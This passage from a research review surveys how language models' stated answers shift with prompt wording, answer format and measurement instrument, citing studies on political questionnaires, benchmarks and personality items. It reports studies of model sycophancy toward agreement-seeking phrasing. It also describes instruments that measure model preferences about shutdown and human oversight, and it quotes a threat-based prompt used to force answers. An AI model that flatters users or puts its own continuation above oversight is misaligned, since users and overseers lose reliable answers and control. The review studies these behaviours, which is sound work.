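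A model can also show low sensitivity to wording because little in the prompt affects its answers. Kunievsky and Evans asked LLaMA 3B, a small model, how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour at different times, such as mornings and weekends. Wording accounted for only 4% of the variance in its answers, and the time for only 3%. The remaining 93% was variation between answers to identical prompts, so the model gave much the same wide spread of guesses whatever the question.

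One summary score leaves out sampling noise and divides the variance between items by the sum of that variance and the wording variance. The two smallest of the five models scored better than the three larger ones, although the smaller models' answers depended much less on what was asked. If a model gives the same answer to everything, the total variance is zero and the shares of variance can't be calculated.

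The decomposition also uses only averages and variances. If a model always answers 4 under one wording and splits its answers evenly between 1 and 7 under another, the wording variance is zero and the whole change is counted as sampling noise. The 1-Wasserstein distance would detect this change.

### When noise passes for a wording effect

Researchers never know the true average answer to a prompt, only the average of the answers they collected. If they collect *n* answers with a sampling variance of $\sigma^2$, that average has a variance of its own, $\sigma^2/n$. A simple calculation mistakes this for an effect of wording:

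$$\text{apparent wording variance}\approx\text{true wording variance}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose wording has no effect on a model's answers, but its repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 1. With one answer per prompt, the apparent wording variance is about 1, and two wordings typically seem to differ by 1.4 points. Averaging five answers per prompt reduces the apparent difference to 0.6 points, and with 25 answers it is still almost 0.3. Researchers who ask each version of a question only once therefore can't distinguish this model from one that wording really affects.

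Kunievsky and Evans suggest collecting at least 20 to 30 answers per prompt in most cases if researchers use the simple calculation. They instead fitted a statistical model that estimates all three variances together and pulls poorly measured averages towards the overall mean. With this method, wording's average share was almost the same with five answers per prompt (15.8%) as with 25 (15.7%).

Sampling more answers to each prompt doesn't make up for testing few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise from sampling answers, which researchers can measure by sampling again, from the noise that comes from testing a limited set of questions. Asking a model about the same 20 policy statements a thousand times gives a precise result for those 20, but another 20 could give a different result.

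### Right and wrong answers

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied the same idea to tests with correct answers. They altered the questions in standard tests with paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces and other changes, and scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. With *D* for the question and *P* for the version of the prompt, the decomposition is

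$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathrm{E}_P[Y\mid D]\right)+\mathrm{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\right]$$

The first term is high when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is high when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a test has four questions, each in four versions. A model answers two of the questions correctly in every version, one correctly in two versions, and one incorrectly in every version. A question answered correctly in a share *q* of its versions has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), so only the question with mixed results contributes to the second term. Its variance is 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four questions. The total variance is 0.234, so the brittleness score is 27%.

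Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their second term includes sampling noise. They therefore describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides some changes. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has the same accuracy as one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

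### Applying the same measures to actions

An action often has no natural score. A model that can delete a file, ask for permission or refuse is choosing between categories, and any numbers assigned to them would be arbitrary. For such cases Kunievsky and Evans replace the variance with entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Entropy is zero if the model always makes the same choice and highest if it makes every choice equally often. For a choice *v*, an item *I* and a wording *P*,

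$$H(v)=I(I;v)+I(P;v\mid I)+H(v\mid I,P)$$

The first term on the right is how much knowing the item helps to predict the choice. The second is how much knowing the wording helps once the item is known, and the third is the unpredictability that remains. Kunievsky and Evans tried this on bank loan decisions, with twelve applicants, ten paraphrases of the instructions and 25 answers for each combination. They suggest a similar test of whether AI agents doing a statistical analysis choose different variables when the user phrases the task differently.

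For a written action, such as a letter about banning petrol cars, a person or another model has to score the letter's stance. Random scoring errors add to the sampling noise. But a letter may also repeat phrases from the request, and if those phrases sway the scorer, the error will look like an effect of wording on the model. Comparing actions with direct answers on different items would also be misleading, because the choice of items could change wording's share of the variation even if the model were equally steady in both.

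## How far stated answers move when the question is reworded

When a question is reworded but keeps its meaning, a model's answer usually shifts without reversing. Models often don't reverse their answers even when the new wording means the opposite. Both effects vary widely between models and kinds of question. Most of the detailed evidence on opinions comes from political statements.

### Early results on political questionnaires

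By February 2024, twelve papers had used the Political Compass to measure the politics of language models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed them and found that only three had tested their results in any way beyond repeating the same prompts. They then tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 themselves. They kept the test's 62 propositions unchanged and reworded only the question before them, in ten slightly different ways.

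Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved it from -3.6 to -6.0 on the economic axis and from -5.2 to -3.5 on the social axis, so it looked further left and less libertarian. GPT-3.5 moved from -1.5 to -3.2 on the economic axis and from -1.9 to -4.4 on the social axis when the wording changed from "perceives" to "state your opinion". Each model moved farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's website placed them in 2020.

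Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. The contradictions were concentrated in 14 of the 62 propositions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

The design makes such contradictions fairly easy to produce. The test has no neutral option, and Röttger and colleagues took one answer per prompt at temperature 0. A model that is almost evenly split can therefore give either answer, and using ten wordings makes a contradiction more likely. Both models are also long out of date.

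Ceron and colleagues reworded the statements themselves and compared six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B to 70B). Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts. For the five smaller models, Cohen's kappa between answers to the original statements and answers to the paraphrases was 0.52 to 0.66. For the largest, Llama 2 70B, it was 0.89, almost the same as the students' 0.90. But no model came close to the students on reversed statements. For negations, the students' kappa was -0.69 and the best models' was -0.36. The two 7B models did no better on the reversals than random answers would have.

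Rewording the instruction also affected small models more. Llama 2 7B took the same side under all six instructions on only 36% of the statements, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the left-wing leaning reported for language models was reliable only in models with at least 20 billion parameters. Too few of the smaller models' answers passed the tests to support a claim about their political leaning.

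### Changing only the grammar

Huang and colleagues tested one grammatical change at a time on four open models to see which changes matter. The table gives the typical shift for each rewrite in points on the seven-point scale, calculated from their wording variances. The last two rows give the typical difference between two answers to the same prompt and between answers to two different policy statements.

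| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-verb construction | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Active/passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Semantic opposite | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| *Same prompt, asked twice* | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3 |
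| *Two different statements* | 2.1–2.3 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.0 |

Most rewordings that keep the meaning move the average answer by between half a point and a little over one point. Chance explains very little of this, because noise alone would typically make two averages of 30 answers differ by at most about 0.1 of a point.

A statement's topic affects the answer more than its phrasing does, though not by a wide margin. In all four models, rewriting a statement as an it-cleft ("It is X that...") moved the answer more than half as far as replacing it with a statement about a different policy. Replacing "request" with "make a request for" had the smallest effect, perhaps because it keeps the word order the same.

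Replacing a statement with its opposite caused the largest shifts. The published formula doesn't show how the researchers compared scores for reversed statements, but the figures are too small to count successful reversals as shifts, so they probably measure how far answers were from a perfect reversal. Gemma-3-4B typically missed a perfect reversal by about two points. People don't reverse their answers perfectly either, and Huang and colleagues had no human answers on the same scale, so it is unclear how much of this distance is a fault in the model.

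The flip rate, which counts only changes to the wrong side between two clear answers, showed a much smaller effect. Depending on the rewrite, it ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for Gemma-3-4B, 0% to 19.0% for Gemma-3-12B, 0% to 23.0% for Qwen3-4B and 0% to 14.3% for Qwen3-14B. Rates were lowest for support-verb constructions and highest for reversals. In the two larger models, only reversals produced enough flips to study where inside the model the flips arose. In Qwen3-4B, it-clefts did too, and in Gemma-3-4B, every rewrite did except the support-verb construction.

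Combining two rewrites generally raised the flip rate. These are some of the 14 combinations that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Combination | Should the answer reverse? | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive + support verb | No | 15.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Passive + it-cleft | No | 15.2% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| Negation + opposite | No | 32.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 6.5% |
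| Negation + it-cleft | Yes | 30.5% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| Negation + wh-cleft | Yes | 35.2% | 33.0% | 48.3% | 28.6% |

A negation and an opposite cancel out, as in "should not be unable to request", so the model should return to its first answer, and the larger models usually did. All four models had more trouble with a negation inside a wh-cleft (a sentence structured like "What she wants is a refund"). Qwen3-4B failed to reverse its answer in 48.3% of these pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Many such sentences are awkward and unlikely to be written by users, so the failure rates for combinations may overstate what happens in ordinary use.

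### Why larger models look steadier

The larger model in each family had lower flip rates, which fits what Ceron and colleagues found two years earlier. But the larger models also took a clear position less often, so more statements were left out of their counts, and this explains some of the difference. Depending on the rewrite, 54% to 68% of Qwen3-4B's answers were clear, compared with 40% to 56% of Qwen3-14B's.

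The typical shifts don't have this problem, because they cover every statement, and they also shrank as models grew. But the differences between statements shrank too. Gemma-3-12B's answers were closer together than Gemma-3-4B's, whatever the policy, and Qwen3-14B's were closer together than Qwen3-4B's. A model whose answers stay near the middle of the scale will show small shifts of every kind.

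Dividing the wording variance by the total variance corrects for this, and the resulting shares can be compared fairly within each family because both models rated the same statements. For it-clefts, wording accounts for 24% of the variance in both Gemma models, 29% in the smaller Qwen model and 25% in the larger one. For negations, the share is 50% in the smaller Gemma model and 49% in the larger, while in Qwen it rises from 40% in the smaller model to 49% in the larger. Only for passives is the share clearly lower in the larger model of both families, at about 12% compared with 21% in Gemma-3-4B and 18% in Qwen3-4B. Most of the larger models' apparent gain in steadiness is therefore a move towards neutral answers.

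Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better calibrated and so less overconfident. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, a standard that is hard to apply to a policy question with no right answer. Still, a neutral answer may be sensible when a model's training data contains strong arguments on both sides.

The earlier study found the reverse, with Llama 2 70B giving a statistically clear answer on more than 80% of the statements and Mistral 7B on only about 40%. The results may differ because Ceron and colleagues asked for one of two sides, whereas the newer study's seven-point scale has a midpoint. The models also came from different families and years. The newer study tested only four models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, so it can't settle how size affects steadiness, and it provides no direct evidence about the much larger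 models that most people use.

### Yes-or-no opinions

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested larger commercial models in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*. They wrote 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education with the help of a language model, and five rewordings of each. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", once per question, at a temperature of 0.

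Across rewordings of the same question, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer about 90% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did so somewhat less often. This measure gives higher scores than counting how many pairs of answers match.

Cohen's kappa between the original questions and the rewordings separated the models more sharply. It was 0.64 to 0.67 for the first three models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that these two are more sensitive to wording, but the low kappa may have another explanation. The two models gave the same answer as each other to 92.9% of the prompts, which would be likely if both answered "Yes" to nearly everything. In that case, kappa can be low even when answers rarely change.

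Some of the changed answers may also be reasonable. One question asked whether higher education should be free for students, and a rewording asked whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could consider free tuition fair and still think the money would be better spent elsewhere. Only one person checked the rewordings, and corrected about 7% of them. Wording therefore probably affects the three steadier models less than a 10% rate of deviating answers suggests. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

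### Phrases that ask for agreement

Users often show which answer they want. Takayama and colleagues added agreement-seeking phrases to yes/no questions, and many models then answered "Yes" more often. The models were also especially inconsistent when an antonym reversed the question, much as the political models were. An earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after each change. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the inconsistency.

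This seems to conflict with the bias towards "no" in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, but that study used a different baseline. It started from a choice between two named options, then turned the first option into a yes/no question. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) showed with 106 models that the choice of baseline can determine whether a phrase appears to raise or lower agreement.

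Parikh asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. The questions covered both options in each decision, so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The neutral version asked, for example, "Is Luna the better choice?" Two other versions turned the question into a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?" Each model gave 160 yes/no replies to each version. On average, models agreed 48% of the time with the neutral question, 41% with "right?" and 68% with "maybe?" All but three models agreed more often with the tentative version than with the confident one.

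Tone explains only part of the 27-point gap. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model can accept for both names. Parikh repeated the test with "Should I go with Luna?", which leaves less room for this reading. The gap fell to 21 points but remained in nearly every model.

The wording of the neutral question also made a large difference. Agreement was 31% when the prompt listed both names and 71% when it asked whether to go with Luna. These questions are similar but not identical, since a person can be happy with a name without thinking it better than another. The effect of adding "right?" depended on which neutral question it was compared with. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", the tag significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in 8. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", it lowered agreement in 81 models and raised it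 in none.

Parikh's study is the only one of these to include models released in autumn 2026, and it suggests that wording affects newer models differently, but not less. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", asking with "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1-Sol. In Anthropic's models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to -39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But stating the same preference plainly, by writing "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, including models in which "right?" had lowered it.

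### Personality questionnaires

Answers to questions about a model's own character show a similar mixture. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models two standard personality questionnaires with 71 items in total, and 100 rewordings of each item. The models rated each item from 1 to 5 at a temperature of 0. For comparison, the researchers also kept the original wording and shuffled the question order 250 times.

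Changing only the order of the items had a large effect. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3, so two answers typically differed by more than 0.4 of a point. Rewording the items produced significantly more variation than shuffling them in the four larger models, but not in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters.

Large models aren't necessarily more sensitive to wording than small ones, since their answers varied less overall. The small models' answers changed a great deal when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so question order may have masked any additional effect of wording. Four models are also too few to say much about the effect of size.

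As with the neutral answers to policy statements, the larger models may be steadier because of where their answers fall on the scale, in this case near the ends. These models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic than people typically do, and Tosato and colleagues point out that an answer near the end of a scale has less room to vary.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering made a model's answers steadier. It usually made them less steady, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because a model's reasoning could lead to different answers on different runs. The experiment varied the order of the questions, not their wording, but it gives little reason to expect reasoning to remove the effect of phrasing.

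### Questions with a right answer

Rewording a factual question can change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, using five rewordings of each four-option question. On average, models gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and three or four different answers to fewer than 6%. If rewording changed answers only because models misread unusual sentences, it should affect opinion questions as much as factual ones.

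On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models also scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, and only one scored higher. The unfamiliar phrasing may have made the questions harder, or the models may have seen the original questions and answers in their training data, which would mean the original scores were too high.

Among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. This fits how models choose answers, since they give nearly all the probability to one option when they know a fact, but often spread it across several when asked for a contested opinion. Among the smaller models, the correlation was -0.51, because some of the least accurate gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

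In the newest large comparison, Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing mostly did little harm to accuracy. They tried three kinds of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop that any of the three caused. That drop averaged 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0 and 1.2 points for six open models. GPT-5 was the exception, with a drop of 5.7 points, but it ran with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and changed spacing lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points.

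Accuracy can drop only slightly even when many answers change, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. The paraphrases may also have been easier than the originals. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues note that models may process text written by other models more easily.

Their brittleness scores look much worse than these drops. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in performance for most open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. But these shares don't isolate the effect of rewording, because they combine paraphrases with typing errors, stray quotation marks and other changes, and they include sampling noise.

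The overall ranking of models is fairly stable when questions are reworded, but the order of two models with similar scores isn't. In the study of 34 models, the rankings on the original and reworded questions had a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, and at 0.9 about 5% of all pairs of models change places. Romanou and colleagues reported that a single alteration changed the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. Both results can be true, because six models form 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% chance of changing places, at least one would do so 54% of the time.

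Rewording the instruction can matter more than rewording the question. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin rewrote the instructions for four reasoning benchmarks in several styles and found that style alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points.

### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Some of the apparent instability may come from how answers are scored. Suppose the correct answer is "the United Kingdom", and a model writes exactly that under one wording of the prompt but "Britain" under another. A program that accepts only an exact match marks the second answer wrong, so the model looks unstable even though it meant the same thing both times.

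Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this objection with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates. They used two rigid scoring methods, which either matched the text of the answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, and a more flexible one, in which another language model judged whether the answer was correct. Under the flexible method, scores varied much less between templates and the rankings of the models agreed more closely. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be largely a product of the evaluation.

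The objection applies most strongly to the study of 34 models, which took the most probable next token as each model's answer. Six of the models had almost identical scores of about 24%, roughly what guessing would give. They included Gemma 7B and the base version of Mistral Nemo, although close relatives of both averaged about 60% on the same questions. The scoring method is a more likely cause of these low scores than a lack of knowledge. But if the six models returned the same option every time, as their scores suggest, the study also counted them as perfectly consistent. Rigid scoring can therefore hide instability as well as create it, so the average of 15% to 30% could be too high or too low.

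Romanou and colleagues also asked models to answer the multiple-choice benchmarks with a single letter, so some of the drop in scores from stray quotation marks or line breaks may come from correct answers given in the wrong form. Paraphrasing had a small effect, which leaves less for formatting errors to explain, except perhaps in GPT-5.

The objection is weaker for opinions, because "agree" and "disagree" are different answers, and so are 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale. More lenient scoring would still show that GPT-3.5 changed its answer about sex outside marriage, and that Qwen3-4B gave the same answer to a policy and its negation. Röttger and colleagues discarded almost no answers in that experiment, since at least 98% were valid. Ceron and colleagues ran a somewhat greater risk of error because they searched longer replies for the first recognisable label, but they checked a sample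 of the results by hand.

Parikh's results are more vulnerable in one respect, because the models had to answer "Yes" or "No". A model couldn't say that both names are lovely, so a "No" may be a refusal to choose. For this reason, the study counted only how often models agreed. It also avoided using another model as a judge, since a judge inclined to agree could distort the scores. A judge model may also respond to wording, so using one in place of a rigid scorer doesn't guarantee a cleaner measurement.

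One version of the objection still applies to all the opinion studies. A model might hold much the same mixed view under every wording, and express it in much the same way if it could write a paragraph. But if it must answer with one digit or word, it might give a 4 to one wording and a 5 to another. The shift would be real, but it would reflect how the model turns its view into a permitted answer more than any change in the view.

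## How the answer format changes the answer

Most of the experiments so far reworded the question or the instruction and kept the answer format fixed. Changing the format, for example from yes or no to a seven-point scale or free text, can also change the answer, even if the question stays the same.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gives an example from a test of gender bias. A girl finds her maths class too easy, and a boy in the class is scared of failing because maths is too hard. When Gemma-3-12B was asked who was bad at maths and given the options "the boy", "the girl" and "undetermined", it chose "undetermined". When it had to rate the statement that the boy is bad at maths, it strongly disagreed. When it answered in free text, it wrote "The boy."

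These tasks are not quite equivalent. Choosing the boy rules out the girl, but a model asked to agree or disagree can say that both are bad at maths, or that neither is. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore warn that a new format may change a model's decision and not just how the model expresses it.

### Making a model choose

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass with its four possible answers, but didn't tell them to pick one. A version of Mistral 7B picked an answer most often, for 75.8% of the propositions. Llama 2 7B picked one for 6.5%, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an answer. In 95 of them the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

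Most earlier studies used a forced choice, with no neutral option and no way to abstain. Röttger and colleagues tried four instructions to choose, the strongest of which said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick an answer. GPT-3.5 then picked one at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instruction included a threat. A published political score may therefore describe a position that the model gives only when pushed to choose, and a different instruction to choose may produce no score at all.

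The team then removed the options and asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to give their opinions in free text, for example in a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the texts, and its labels almost always matched those of human readers. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions under multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

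These texts still count as stated answers, because the prompt asked for the model's opinion. They were somewhat steadier under rewording than the multiple-choice answers. Mistral contradicted itself on 10 propositions instead of 14, and GPT-3.5 on 13 instead of 23. But 79% of the texts that people checked disagreed with the proposition, which may explain the difference.

### Labels, order and scales

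Some format changes alter only how the task is presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. The original prompt called the two scenarios "Case 1" and "Case 2". When the researchers changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B chose (B) in nearly all its valid answers, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

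If the scenarios are balanced, a model that always picks the same label should show no moral preference. The scenarios in the original experiment weren't balanced. When the choice was between older and younger people, Case 1 spared the older group about three quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value older people more.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested 16 versions of the prompt. The table shows how often a model's choice of whom to spare differed from its choice under the original prompt.

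| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swap, scenarios stay in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios swap, labels stay in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Double bars separate the parts of the prompt | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

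Mistral 7B seems to have chosen mainly by position. It usually picked the same scenario when the labels were swapped, but switched to the other one when the scenarios changed places.

Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The double bars shouldn't affect a moral judgment, but Llama 3.1 70B changed 11% of its choices when they appeared. The effect of the new labels on that model may therefore be much smaller than 20%. By the strictest measure, the model made the same choice in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. That result is also hard to interpret, because one random change among the 16 answers is enough to exclude a dilemma. Models were far more accurate across the versions when people died in one scenario and were spared in the other, so the format mattered most when the choice was difficult.

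Answer scales in opinion surveys cause the same problem. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,235 opinion questions five reworded answer scales and six option orders, using four ways of labelling the options. They tested eight open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The untuned models favoured options near the start of the list and sometimes switched to the opposite end of the scale for the same question.

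Instruction tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about half. The typical shift depends on the square root of the variance, so it fell by only about 30%. When the options were in random order, removing their labels made the tuned models' answers more consistent. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between a label and the option attached to it.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared shifts of this kind with differences of opinion between countries. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers. A study that looks for the country whose people answer most like a model could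 therefore pick a different country if it listed the options in reverse.

### Multiple choice and free text

Changing the format can also reverse a comparison between models. Of the three small models that Merzlyakova and colleagues tested for gender bias, Mistral 7B was the most biased under multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Free text made it easier for a model to give a noncommittal answer, which the test counts as unbiased.

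Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a similar reversal in larger models. Five models answered matched questions in both formats. On the 70 that tested sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic answer 42% of the time under multiple choice and 75% in free text. GPT-5.2 rose only from 57% to 60%, so it did better than Claude under multiple choice and worse in free text. Both models may have been more sycophantic under multiple choice because that format showed them the sycophantic answer, whereas in free text they had to produce it.

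On exam questions from MMLU, though, the five models did worse in free text, answering 76% correctly compared with 85% under multiple choice, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the free text, so the gaps between formats also include any difference between the two scoring methods.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly favoured the larger group more strongly than the training data did. When they reasoned first, the balance of their answers stayed close to the balance in the data.

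Not every comparison finds large effects. Moore, Deshpande and Yang used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found GPT-4o and several large open models relatively consistent (*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*). Their comparisons included multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. The effect of format may look larger in studies that focus on moral dilemmas and disputed political claims, where a model is more likely to be evenly split between answers.

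### Five instruments for the same preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how far a model's apparent preferences depend on the instrument. An instrument is the complete procedure for getting and scoring an answer, including the wording and the answer format. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they used different models, instruments and outcomes, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement.

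Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concerned the model itself, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations, doing repetitive work or remaining under human oversight. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, faced every outcome through five instruments, with five repeats:

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
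|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described outcomes | How strongly it prefers each outcome, based on which ones it chooses |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points in an imagined game, where one option also brings the outcome at a numbered intensity | The intensity at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Play the same game, with the intensity described in words | The intensity at which it stops taking the points |
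| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome it would trade for another | The logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predict which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Calculated as for forced choice |

For forced choice and self-prediction, Hung used a Thurstonian model, in which the appeal of each outcome varies randomly around an average. Hung estimated these averages from how often one outcome was preferred to another.

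The five kinds of score have different units, so Hung standardised them to give the 15 outcomes the same average and spread for every combination of model and instrument. As a result, the study can show whether a model prefers oversight to repetitive work, for example, but not whether one model has stronger preferences overall than another.

The next step was to split the variance, much as Kunievsky and Evans did for items, wordings and sampling noise:

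| Source of variation | What it measures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Preferences that all models share on all instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument by outcome | Changes that an instrument causes in all models alike | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by outcome | A model's own preferences, the same on every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | A model's own preferences, different on each instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
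| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Excluding noise, the variance in a model's own preferences is 0.0279 + 0.1963 = 0.2242, and 87.6% of that (0.1963) comes from the part that changes with the instrument. If a study using one instrument finds that a model dislikes being shut down more than other models do, a study using a different instrument may well not find the same.

Imperfect estimates would make the five instruments appear to disagree somewhat even if they all measured the same thing. Hung simulated 200 studies with no instrument effect and got an average of 27.8%, with a maximum of 44.2%. The real figure is well above that range, and it stayed above 77% when Hung left out any one model, any one instrument, or the four outcomes that fitted the verbal ramp poorly.

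Instruments that were nearly the same agreed with each other. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.99 between forced choice and self-prediction, and 0.86 between the two ramps. But forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and -0.29 with the verbal one. The negative correlation could come from a mistake in the direction of the verbal scale, part of which Hung had to write for the study, but that wouldn't explain the lack of agreement with the numerical ramp.

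### The generalisability coefficient

The same variances show how far the results would hold up with new instruments and new repeats. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the measured variance that comes from the stable preferences researchers want to measure. It runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually ask for at least 0.80 before they use a test to make decisions about individuals. For $n_i$ instruments with $n_r$ repeats each, the formula is

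$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the model-by-outcome variance, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the three-way variance and $\sigma^2_e$ the residual. Averaging over several instruments reduces the effect of each one, so the formula divides the three-way variance by the number of instruments. It divides the residual by the total number of answers.

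If we set the model-by-outcome variance (0.0279) to 1, the three-way variance is 0.1963/0.0279 = 7.04 and the residual is 0.3279/0.0279 = 11.75.

- **One instrument, used once:** G = 1/(1 + 7.04 + 11.75) = 1/19.79, or 0.051.
- **Five instruments, five repeats:** G = 1/(1 + 7.04/5 + 11.75/25) = 1/2.88, which is 0.348 before rounding.
- **Enough instruments for 0.80:** the two error terms must add up to 0.25, because 1/1.25 = 0.80. With five repeats, each instrument has an error of 7.04 + 11.75/5 = 9.39. Dividing 9.39 by 0.25 gives 37.6, so a study would need about 38 instruments.

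Repeating one instrument endlessly would remove the residual, but the coefficient would still be only 1/(1 + 7.04), or 0.124. This is the share of a model's own preferences that doesn't depend on the instrument.

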